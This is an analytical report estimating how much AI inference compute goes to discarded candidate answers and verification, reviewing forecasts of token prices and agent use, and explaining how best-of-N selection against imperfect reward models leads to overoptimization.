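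### Low, middle and high scenarios

The scenarios divide deployed inference into four kinds of traffic. The agents' row includes non-coding agents because OpenRouter's data doesn't separate them from coding agents. The estimates assume that both kinds check equally often. Each cell gives the low, middle and high values.

| Traffic | Share of all compute | Spent on discarded candidates and scoring |
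|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 45 / 30 / 15% | 0 / 1 / 10% |
| Ordinary API calls | 34.5 / 29 / 21% | 0.5 / 2 / 8% |
| Agents | 20 / 40 / 60% | 0.5 / 3 / 13% |
| Premium tiers | 0.5 / 1 / 4% | 50 / 75 / 89% |

The high value for agents' share of compute, 60%, is the top of the range derived from OpenRouter's list prices. The middle value is lower because OpenRouter attracts developers and leaves out the big consumer apps. The low value allows for the possibility that agents mostly run on small models. The split of the remainder between chat and ordinary API calls, such as sorting emails or extracting data from invoices, is a guess.

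The values for chat are based on indirect evidence that ChatGPT's instant answers are single samples. A high value of 10% would be right if a fifth of chat compute went to services that generate two replies and discard one. Google could plausibly account for that fifth if it still drafts several versions of each answer, and companion apps may add a little.

There is hardly any evidence for API calls, because developers can run their own voting or best-of-N, which a provider sees only as separate requests. The high value assumes that developers use a tenth of their compute for best-of-four, and the lower values are guesses.

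Developers sometimes start several agent attempts at a task and keep only one. The middle value assumes that 5% of agents' compute goes to tasks with three attempts each, so about 3% of it goes to discarded attempts. The high value assumes that 20% goes to such tasks. The 5% and 20% are guesses, because neither OpenAI nor Coder publishes how often customers use their best-of-N features.

There is slightly better evidence for the premium tiers' share of compute. By the unofficial count given earlier, GPT-5.5 Pro handled 5.69 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter, only 0.02% of the 28 trillion in Clark's figure. At $30 or more per million, those tokens cost customers at least $171,000. According to OnlyCFO, the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from 77 cents in January 2025 to 14 cents in late September 2026. At prices in that range, 28 trillion tokens cost between $3.9 million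 and $21.6 million, so GPT-5.5 Pro accounted for between 1% and 4% of spending, or a little more. Its share of compute was probably lower if OpenAI earns a larger margin on it than providers earn on other models.

The shares discarded within premium tiers come from applying the formula to two candidates, four candidates, and eight candidates with a small amount of compute for scoring. Providers don't disclose the real numbers, and if they merge drafts instead of choosing one, even 50% may be too high.

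In the middle scenario, chat adds 0.3 percentage points, API calls 0.6, agents 1.2 and premium tiers 0.75, for a narrow share of 2.8%. The broad measure also counts checks. Agents use 40% of compute, and 97% of that remains after subtracting the 1.2 points already counted. A fifth of the remainder goes to checking, which adds 7.8 points.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks within agents' kept work | 10% | 20% | 40% |
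| Narrow share of all compute | 0.5% | 2.8% | 14.5% |
| Broad share of all compute | 2.5% | 10.6% | 35.4% |

The high scenario (35%) and the low scenario each require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so they are better treated as outer limits than as serious possibilities. Both measures exclude the compute used by safety classifiers.

### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the middle scenario and moving one input at a time between its low and high values shows which guesses matter. When one kind of traffic takes a larger share of compute, the others' shares shrink in proportion.

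| Input | Range | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks within agents' kept work | 10–40% | 2.8% | 6.7–18.4% |
| Agents' share of compute | 20–60% | 2.8–2.9% | 6.7–14.5% |
| Attempts that agents discard | 0.5–13% | 1.8–6.8% | 9.8–13.8% |
| Chat replies discarded | 0–10% | 2.5–5.5% | 10.3–13.3% |
| Premium tiers' share of compute | 0.5–4% | 2.5–5.0% | 10.3–12.5% |
| API answers discarded | 0.5–8% | 2.4–4.6% | 10.2–12.3% |

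The broad share depends mostly on agents. Changing only how much checking they do and their share of compute moves the broad share from 5%, with both at their low values, to 26%, with both at their high values.

The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a check. The 59% in *Tokenomics* includes the rewriting that follows a review, and applying that figure to all agents would raise the middle estimate from 11% to 26%. Two analysts with the same data could therefore publish very different shares, so a figure for "verification compute" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes rewrites.

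The narrow share barely changes with how much compute agents use, because in the middle scenario agents discard about the same fraction of their work as other uses do on average. It depends more on how often developers run several attempts and keep one. The next most important assumption is about chat, and it depends largely on what one or two companies do. If Google wrote two replies to every message and handled a fifth of the industry's chat, that alone would nearly double the middle estimate.

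The narrow share would also be lower wherever candidates share one reading of the prompt, as in the full-rack example.

### What providers could publish

GitHub and Microsoft are probably best placed to measure part of the broad share. The Copilot sample covers 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 58 calls per session and 125,000 tokens per call. Liu and colleagues describe how each user request starts a loop of model calls and tool use. If the companies labelled the calls that started a test or read its result, and added up the chip time for those calls, they could replace the most influential guess in the table with a measurement from real work.

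To make the narrow share measurable, a provider would need to publish the average number of complete answers it generates for each one it delivers, separately for free chat, paid chat, its API and its premium modes. It would also need to say whether the system picks one answer or merges several, and how much chip time its scoring models use. OpenAI could settle the premium row by publishing these numbers for pro mode, and Google could settle most of the chat row by saying whether Gemini still drafts more than one reply.

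Chip time is a better unit for these disclosures than tokens because it already reflects caching, model size and the extra compute that output tokens require. A single company-wide percentage, with a clear definition of what it includes, would be more informative than any of the estimates above. It would also reveal very little about exactly how premium modes work, which providers may not want competitors to know.

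## Forecasts of cheaper inference and heavier agent use

In the middle scenario, discarded candidates and scoring take about 3% of inference compute in late 2026. Analysts have published many forecasts for 2028 or 2030, but these cover token prices or total spending on inference, and neither determines that share. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month and pays $1 for a single attempt at each. If the price falls to 10 cents and the firm assigns 20,000 tasks, still with one attempt at each, its monthly bill doubles to $2,000 but it discards no answers.

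### How fast prices are falling

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to businesses, forecast in March that running a model with a trillion weights would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A tenfold fall over five years is about 37% a year. Gartner expects the savings to come from better chips and model designs, fuller use of hardware, and moving some work to users' own devices. In its scenarios, costs stay considerably higher if providers run a mix of available chips rather than only the newest. Gartner reserves the full analysis for clients, so outsiders can't check the assumptions.

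Gartner's forecast compares models of the same size. Customers care more about what a model can do, and a small new model often matches a large old one, so prices for a given level of performance fall much faster than prices for a given model size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

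To separate the effects of better technology from those of thinner profit margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to serve. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that figure a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.75.

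*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a method closer to that of an official price index. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale. Individual models' prices fell only about 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that the price of a token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a range from 10% to nearly 60%. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini arrived. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

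| Source | What stays the same | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner (forecast) | Size of the model | 37% or more |
| Zhu | The model itself | 7% |
| Zhu | Capability, per token | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, for the whole test | 80–90% |

Zhu's figures are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues partly because Zhu covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest model at each level. Zhu's figures also leave out discounts for cached prompts and batch jobs. A customer buying extra samples would want those discounts, so the price of extra samples may have fallen faster than Zhu's figures indicate.

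Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence that tasks aren't getting cheaper, because Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. An earlier study by Emberson and Roodman, which Zhu cites, found that the cost of completing a task had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't refute that finding because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the study's cost frontier.

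Customers who always want the best model have had to pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### More tokens per task

Gartner estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If the cost of a token falls tenfold between 2025 and 2030, an agent's task in 2030 would cost a provider 0.5 to 3 times as much as a chatbot's task in 2025. Gartner expects total inference costs to rise because people will use so many more tokens.

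In August, Gartner (2026) went further and forecast that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Its public statement doesn't define a workflow or explain how it reached the number. If the cost of a token falls 37% a year for two years, a workflow would have to use 12 or 13 times as many tokens for its cost to rise fivefold. The increase in tokens could be smaller if workflows switch to more expensive models, and Gartner expects new capabilities to need "more, and often more expensive, tokens".

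At October 2026 prices, a firm could easily spend five times as much per workflow by changing its model or adding agents, without generating any candidates that it discards. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model, a difference of more than 150 times. Using several coordinated agents instead of one multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the group of models.

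Gartner also expects inference to rise from 55% of spending on AI-optimised cloud infrastructure in 2026 to 59% in 2027, according to ITPro's *Agentic AI is spurring a ‘fundamental shift’ in cloud infrastructure consumption*. The total for 2026 is only $42 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so Gartner's category must leave out much of the industry. Gartner's figures also don't show how providers divide their inference compute between answers they deliver and answers they discard.

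Gartner sells companies advice on controlling costs, so it has an interest in persuading them that AI costs are hard to control. Its forecasts may still be right, but they can change quickly. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner raised its forecast for 2030 spending on data-centre systems by 58% in a single quarterly update, from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion.

### Goldman's simulated agents

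Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that global token use will rise 24-fold, from about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026 to 120 quadrillion by 2030. The bank's analysts designed hypothetical agents for jobs such as booking travel, writing software and entering data, counted the tokens each would need, and multiplied by the number of people they expected to use each agent.

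*Ny stor analyse af næste fase i AI-revolutionen* (Langer, 2026), an article in a Danish business newsletter, reprints long extracts from the full report. The extracts show that Goldman broke each job into steps, including validation checks and repeated attempts after errors. The coding agent, for instance, runs tests, reviews the code for security problems and revises it until it passes. It uses about 7 million tokens a day, which cost roughly $13.

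Of the published forecasts, these simulations come closest to estimating the selection and verification share. Goldman counted checks as part of each agent's work and expects richer agents to do more of them. But neither the bank's public article nor the extracts give a total for the tokens used in checking, and the repeated attempts are mostly corrections to one piece of work. More of these attempts would affect only the broad share, which would count the checks but not the rewriting.

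Under Goldman's forecast of token use, total spending could also fall or rise sharply, depending on how fast the cost of a token falls. Goldman says chipmakers are cutting that cost by 60–70% a year. If that continued for four years, serving 24 times as many tokens would cost 40–80% less than today. At Gartner's slower rate of decline, 37% a year, it would cost nearly four times as much as today.

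Estimates of current token use also differ. In the same month as Goldman's report, Epoch AI cited the research firm Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Goldman's figure for 2030 would be a ninefold increase from that base. Later in the year, I/O Fund's *AI Token Demand Shattering Forecasts* put current use at 11 quadrillion a month and suggested that Goldman's forecast was too low. I/O Fund writes for technology investors, so it has reason to favor that conclusion. Goldman's report also recommends shares in Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which sell the chips needed to process the extra tokens.

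Higher token use doesn't mean proportionally more generated text, since most of the tokens agents use are cached input that they reread. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) priced coding tasks at the rates of Kimi K3, an open model. When the agent did little thinking, cached input made up 90% of tokens but only 27% of spending. Doubling the cached input alone would have raised token use by 90% and spending by 27%, without producing any more answers to choose from.

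### Will there be enough chips?

Prices may stop falling if demand grows faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated the world's inference capacity from the number of recent Nvidia racks in operation and the speed its serving model estimates for each. Computing power is growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, so computing power sets the long-run limit. For demand, Epoch used the number of tokens Google processes and Exponential View's worldwide count, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year.

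If both trends continued, demand would outgrow capacity by a factor of almost three each year. They can't continue for long, because people can't use more tokens than chips produce. Epoch expects the price of large models to rise until some customers move to smaller ones, leaving the largest for valuable work such as coding.

It's harder to say whether the shortage has already arrived. Epoch estimated that capacity at the end of 2025 was between 500 million output tokens a second with very long prompts and 20 billion with short ones, for a model with a trillion weights. It estimated potential demand from software engineers at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, assuming that every programmer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as has been reported at Apple and Meta. These ranges overlap so much that the answer depends mainly on how long the prompts are and how similar other employers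 are to Apple and Meta.

Epoch also acknowledges that raw token counts don't reflect model size, which could account for much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold improvement each year. Multiplied by a 3.4-fold increase in computing power, that gives roughly a tenfold increase in what the world's chips can do at a fixed level of quality. This would match the growth in tokens if customers accepted last year's quality.

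They may not be, and evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage at the top of the market. Goldman observed that the prices of leading models had stopped falling after dropping about 40% a year, which fits the flat stretch that Zhu found. Grayscale's head of research, quoted by Finance.ua, said that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was signing new contracts at higher prices. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

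Goldman thinks chipmakers could catch up in about two years. Epoch has estimated that memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The best models could therefore be scarce while there is plenty of capacity for cheap ones, which are the natural choice for drawing many samples.

### Ord and Epoch on the cost of inference

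Toby Ord has questioned whether customers will be able to afford what the newest agents can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The chart showed how each model's time horizon grew as METR gave the model a larger budget.

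Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly rate he could compare with a programmer's $120. Every model had a "sweet spot" where its hourly rate was lowest, and beyond it longer tasks became rapidly more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 24 times as much ($240 rather than $10). OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability.

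Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that part of the progress METR had recorded came from unsustainable spending. He called this moderate evidence, because the chart covered few models and some of the OpenAI prices may have been too high.

In another essay, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises, Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than extra inference does. By his estimate, matching the effect of 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers will find it hard to train models that do as well without long, expensive answers, and customers will have to keep paying for those answers on every request.

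Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agreed that new abilities can be expensive at first but argued that they soon get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

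Epoch also doubted the estimate about reinforcement learning, since Ord had read it from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on one axis, and training methods have probably improved since then. It accepted that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models, which are often unreliable on other tasks, so real costs could be falling more slowly than the test results suggest.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that bills are also rising because models now do bigger jobs, which can happen without models becoming less efficient. In a separate reply to Ord, Redwood Research compared the cost of using AI for each task with the cost of paying a person to do it. For tasks at the limit of each model's ability, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when Redwood capped spending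 at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

Redwood's comparison seems to me the stronger evidence on whether agents are becoming uneconomic, because Redwood measured the ratio that Ord had to read off a chart. Ord's curves still matter because they show that pushing an individual model to its limit gets very expensive. Epoch's argument is compatible with that, since it concerns what the same result costs a year or two later.

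Most of this dispute is about longer reasoning and longer tasks. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that Ord mostly left out other uses of inference, such as best-of-N, so the returns to extra inference could be better than he thought. If so, customers who have reached the expensive end of one of Ord's curves might do better to buy several shorter attempts, provided they can tell which one succeeded.

### What a tenfold price fall does to the share

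Suppose customers give an AI 1,000 tasks of equal size and pay for 1,030 attempts, because a few tasks get more than one. They discard 30 attempts, so the narrow share is 2.9%, ignoring the cost of scoring. If the price then falls tenfold and their budget stays the same, they can buy 10,300 attempts.

| How customers use the saving | Tasks | Attempts discarded | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely on new tasks | 10,250 | 50 | 0.5% |
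| Ten times as many tasks | 10,000 | 300 | 2.9% |
| Nine times as many tasks | 9,000 | 1,300 | 12.6% |
| Five times as many tasks | 5,000 | 5,300 | 51.5% |

With T tasks and S attempts, the share is 1 − T/S. The price cancels out because customers pay the same for an attempt whether or not they keep it. A lower price raises the share only if the number of attempts grows faster than the number of tasks, even when customers respond by spending more. If they doubled their budget and bought 20,600 attempts for 20,000 tasks, the share would still be 2.9%.

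Tasks can also become longer. Suppose each of the 5,000 tasks in the last row takes twice as much work. The budget then pays for only 5,150 attempts, so customers discard 150 and the share is back to 2.9%. Longer reasoning has the same effect because each attempt uses more of the budget.

### How many more attempts would customers buy?

The buying rule given earlier, p(1 − p)^N × V > c, gives some idea of how customers might respond. Each extra attempt multiplies the left side by 1 − p, where p is the chance of success. If the cost c falls tenfold, customers can keep adding attempts until the left side has also fallen tenfold, which takes

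log 10 / −log(1 − p)

more attempts. At a success rate of 30%, this is about 6.5. A task that justified two attempts now justifies eight or nine, and the share discarded on that task rises from 50% to nearly 90%. This is the best argument for a rising narrow share. Where a free and reliable test exists, even a moderate fall in price should make several attempts normal.

As models improve, the same fall in price justifies far fewer additional attempts. At a success rate of 60% per attempt, a tenfold price fall justifies only 2.5 more attempts, and at 90% it justifies one more.

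The rule also assumes that checking gets cheaper along with everything else. If an attempt costs $2 and checking it takes $5 of a programmer's time, a tenfold fall in the price of tokens cuts the total from $7 to $5.20. At a 30% success rate, that saving justifies less than one more attempt. Cheap tokens will lead to much more selection only where programs or models do the checking.

A customer who draws attempts one at a time and stops at the first success has the same chance of success on each attempt, so a lower price doesn't add attempts to a task that was already worth doing. It does make it worth trying harder tasks that used to cost too much. Attempts at these tasks fail more often, so the share of discarded work still rises, but more slowly than if customers bought a larger batch of attempts for every task.

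### Why the share might rise

Companies are most likely to pay for extra attempts when they use agents, because agents often work in the background on code that already has tests. A company can have an agent attempt the same fix a dozen times overnight at batch prices, but it can't make customers wait that long for a reply.

Better verifiers could matter more than lower prices. The verifier described earlier accepts 10% of wrong answers, so with a model that is right 30% of the time, it can't give users a right answer more than 79% of the time, however many samples they buy. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, eight samples would give a right answer 90% of the time. A developer who improved a verifier that much would give customers a reason to buy more samples even at current prices.

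Falling prices also make verification more affordable. Having a second or third model review each piece of work is hard to justify when a review costs as much as the work, but easier if reviews become ten times cheaper and the value of a correct result stays the same. More review would raise both shares for systems that choose among candidates, and the broad share for agents that revise a single version.

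### Why it might not

Cheaper tokens also make many new tasks worth doing, and Goldman's argument for growth relies mainly on this effect. Goldman calculates that an AI call-centre agent that speaks to customers in real time costs about $92 a day, more than a human worker at some outsourcing firms. As the price falls, companies could use such agents for millions of calls. A caller can't wait while the system compares eight replies, so nearly all of this new work would use single samples, which would lower the narrow share.

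Customers can also spend their savings on a better model, and companies encourage this by releasing more capable models at similar prices. The average list price of the models in Zhu's benchmark data rose about 7% a year even as the price of a given capability fell. For $10, a customer might choose between ten attempts by last year's model and one by this year's. If the old model succeeds 30% of the time and a test can find the successes, ten attempts give a 97% chance of success, and a single attempt by the new model is unlikely to do better. If the old model succeeds only 2% of the time, ten attempts give an 18% chance, and the new model is probably the better choice.

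Some of the fall in prices also comes from extra training that lets small models do the work of large ones, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out. A model made cheaper this way often gets more answers right the first time, so customers have less need of a second attempt.

A chip shortage would limit sampling most in expensive models, where extra samples displace other customers' requests. Customers could still draw many samples from small models, but those need better verifiers because more of their answers are wrong. Diminishing returns also limit sampling. In the AI Security Institute tests described earlier, ten separate attempts scored only 3 points higher than one long attempt with the same number of tokens on a set of real programming tasks.

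### What more agents would do to the two measures

If agents' share of inference compute rose from the middle scenario's 40% to 80%, and people kept using agents the same way, the broad share would rise from about 11% to 18.5%, but the narrow share would rise only from 2.8% to 2.9%. Forecasts of heavy agent use are therefore a good reason to expect more checking, but almost no reason to expect more best-of-N.

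The narrow share would rise much only if customers repeated tasks more often. If agents used 60% of compute and discarded 10% of their work, instead of 3%, the narrow share would reach about 7%. Agents would discard 10% if 15% of their compute went to tasks with three attempts each, up from the 5% assumed for 2026. This is quite plausible for coding, where tests are common and the tools already offer several attempts. I expect a slower rise elsewhere, and perhaps none in chat.

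Better data on total inference spending wouldn't show whether it was moving to sampling and verification. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides the compute of the largest developers into research, training and inference, which is more detail than most forecasts give. In those figures, a provider that went from one answer per request to four would look the same as one that had quadrupled its customers, because both would only show higher inference use.

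## How selecting the best of N answers strains a flawed score

If customers do buy more candidate answers, a reward model or a judge will have to pick the best one for most work outside coding and mathematics. The more candidates it scores, the more likely it is to pick one it has overrated.

### Quality plus error

The score of any answer can be written as

score = quality + error,

where the error is positive if the scorer overrates the answer and negative if it underrates it. The table gives the shopkeeper's four letters the same scores as before, with made-up figures for their true quality.

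| Letter | Score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Third | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 1.8 | +0.1 |

The reward model overrates the winning letter, even though its errors average zero. The third letter wins with a score 0.7 above average, but its true quality is only 0.2 above average. The fourth letter is better, but the shopkeeper never sees it. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this overrating to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

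Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection without reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the real share of a winner's lead is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If answer quality and scoring error have equal variance, half of the top-scoring answer's lead is real. With 16 answers, the top scorer is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than an ordinary answer, although its score is 2.5 higher. With 1,024 answers, it is 2.3 better and its score is 4.6 higher. Users still gain from every extra candidate.

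### When the largest mistake wins

Generating more candidates stops helping if very large scoring errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. With light tails, errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. In a normal distribution, which has light tails, about one error in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, and only one in a billion is more than six.

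If a score's errors have heavy tails, the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows. Suppose errors twice as large are only eight times rarer. If one letter in 100 has an error above 3, one in 800 has an error above 6, and one in 6,400 has an error above 12. A provider that draws 6,400 letters should therefore expect about one error above 12. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of those letters is less than 4 points better than average. The letter with the enormous error therefore gets the highest score, and since the error has nothing to do with quality, the user gets an ordinary letter.

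Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for a system that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. Best-of-N is similar, because a larger N raises the score an answer needs to win. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are independent of quality and have very light tails, average quality keeps rising as long as better answers exist.

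The researchers also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one only 1.9 points above the average, and the chance of Llama writing it was below one in 10^500, so no realistic amount of sampling would find it. This evidence is reassuring, but it covers one small, old model and concerns its scores rather than the errors in them, which could in principle behave differently.

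Independence is harder to defend, because a reward model may make its worst mistakes on one kind of answer. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores very good and very bad letters perfectly. Letters within one standard deviation of average get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. About one draw in a billion produces an excellent letter that scores above 6, while about one in 800 produces an overrated middling letter that does. However many letters the provider draws, the highest scorer will almost certainly be a middling one, even though every error is light-tailed.

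### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers usually measure selection pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the answers a system delivers with those the model would ordinarily write. For each delivered answer, they divide the probability that the system delivers it by the probability that the model writes it in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats. It is zero if selection doesn't change the probabilities.

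For best-of-N, it follows from the formula used earlier for distillation. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × q^(N−1), where q is the fraction of possible answers that score no higher. The logarithm of that is log N + (N − 1) log q. For the winner of N candidates, log q averages −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Square root of KL | Winner outscores an ordinary answer |
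|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.80 | 80% of the time |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.35 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 1.78 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 nats | 2.44 | 99.9% |

Pressure on the score grows slowly with spending. A provider that goes from 4 candidates to 1,024 pays for 256 times as many answers but increases the KL divergence only about ninefold. Doubling N adds less than 0.7 nats.

The KL formula is an upper limit, though many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this. It also shows that N/(N + 1), the source of the last column, is the highest rate at which the selected answer can beat an ordinary one on the score used to select it. The KL formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N −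 1)δ. If the model is writing a letter and would produce any particular version less than once in a billion draws, the gap is at most about 0.002 nats, even with 1,024 candidates. For a yes-or-no question on which the model is evenly split, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is, because there are only two possible answers.

Selecting at every step increases the pressure on the score much faster. Suppose a system writes an answer in ten steps and picks the best of four versions of each. It generates about as much text as four complete answers, but the divergences from the steps can add up to as much as 6.4 nats, more than from picking the best of 1,024 complete answers. Tree search with a flawed step scorer could therefore put a lot of pressure on the score with modest compute.

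### The first careful measurement

Ideally, people would grade thousands of answers to every prompt to measure how quality changes with N. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided that expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion weights. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then had each proxy choose the best of N answers and checked the gold scores of the chosen answers.

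As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly selection improves answers at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the predictions matched the results well.

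The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so the best N depends on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 candidates. A safe N for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to a safe N for another. But the top of the curve is quite flat. With β at 0.25, 16 candidates give 90% of the maximum gain and 1,024 give 95%. A provider that stops early therefore loses little quality and saves most of the cost.

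In the experiments, larger proxies had lower values of β. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on reinforcement learning, where the curve was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to improve the answers and then to make them worse, so equal KL divergences don't represent equal amounts of optimization in the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the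 reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues think the later decline comes mostly from unusual answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and selection will eventually pick answers that are far too long. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from their theorems. Independent, light-tailed errors wouldn't make quality fall, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

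The experiment's main weakness is its use of a gold model as the standard. The gold model and the proxy may share faults, which would make the proxy look better than it is. The gold model's scores may also differ from what people want, and the measured curves don't include that difference.

### Newer models and more data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold standard was a 70-billion-weight Nemotron reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. These answers provided up to 300,000 pairs for training the proxies.

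They wanted to know how far the amount of preference data limits selection. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the provider allows. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it also held when some of the preference labels were wrong. While K is the smaller of the two, more selection helps. Once K passes roughly log M, the proxy doesn't know enough about quality to support more selection, and further pressure mostly exploits its mistakes.

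Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten adds 2.3 to log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N also grows with the logarithm of N, a provider needs about ten times as much preference data to make good use of ten times as many candidates. The benefit of doing both is modest. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory, which assumes every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the highest possible gain by about 10%.

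### Right answers and widely scattered wrong ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how a good reward model can still do harm on questions with a right answer. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both groups are normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With a few candidates, the outcome depends mostly on the averages. With many, the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer because wrong answers vary more. As candidates are added, accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero. This is worse than with the accept-or-reject verifier described earlier, where accuracy levelled off.

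The researchers estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at about

N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)),

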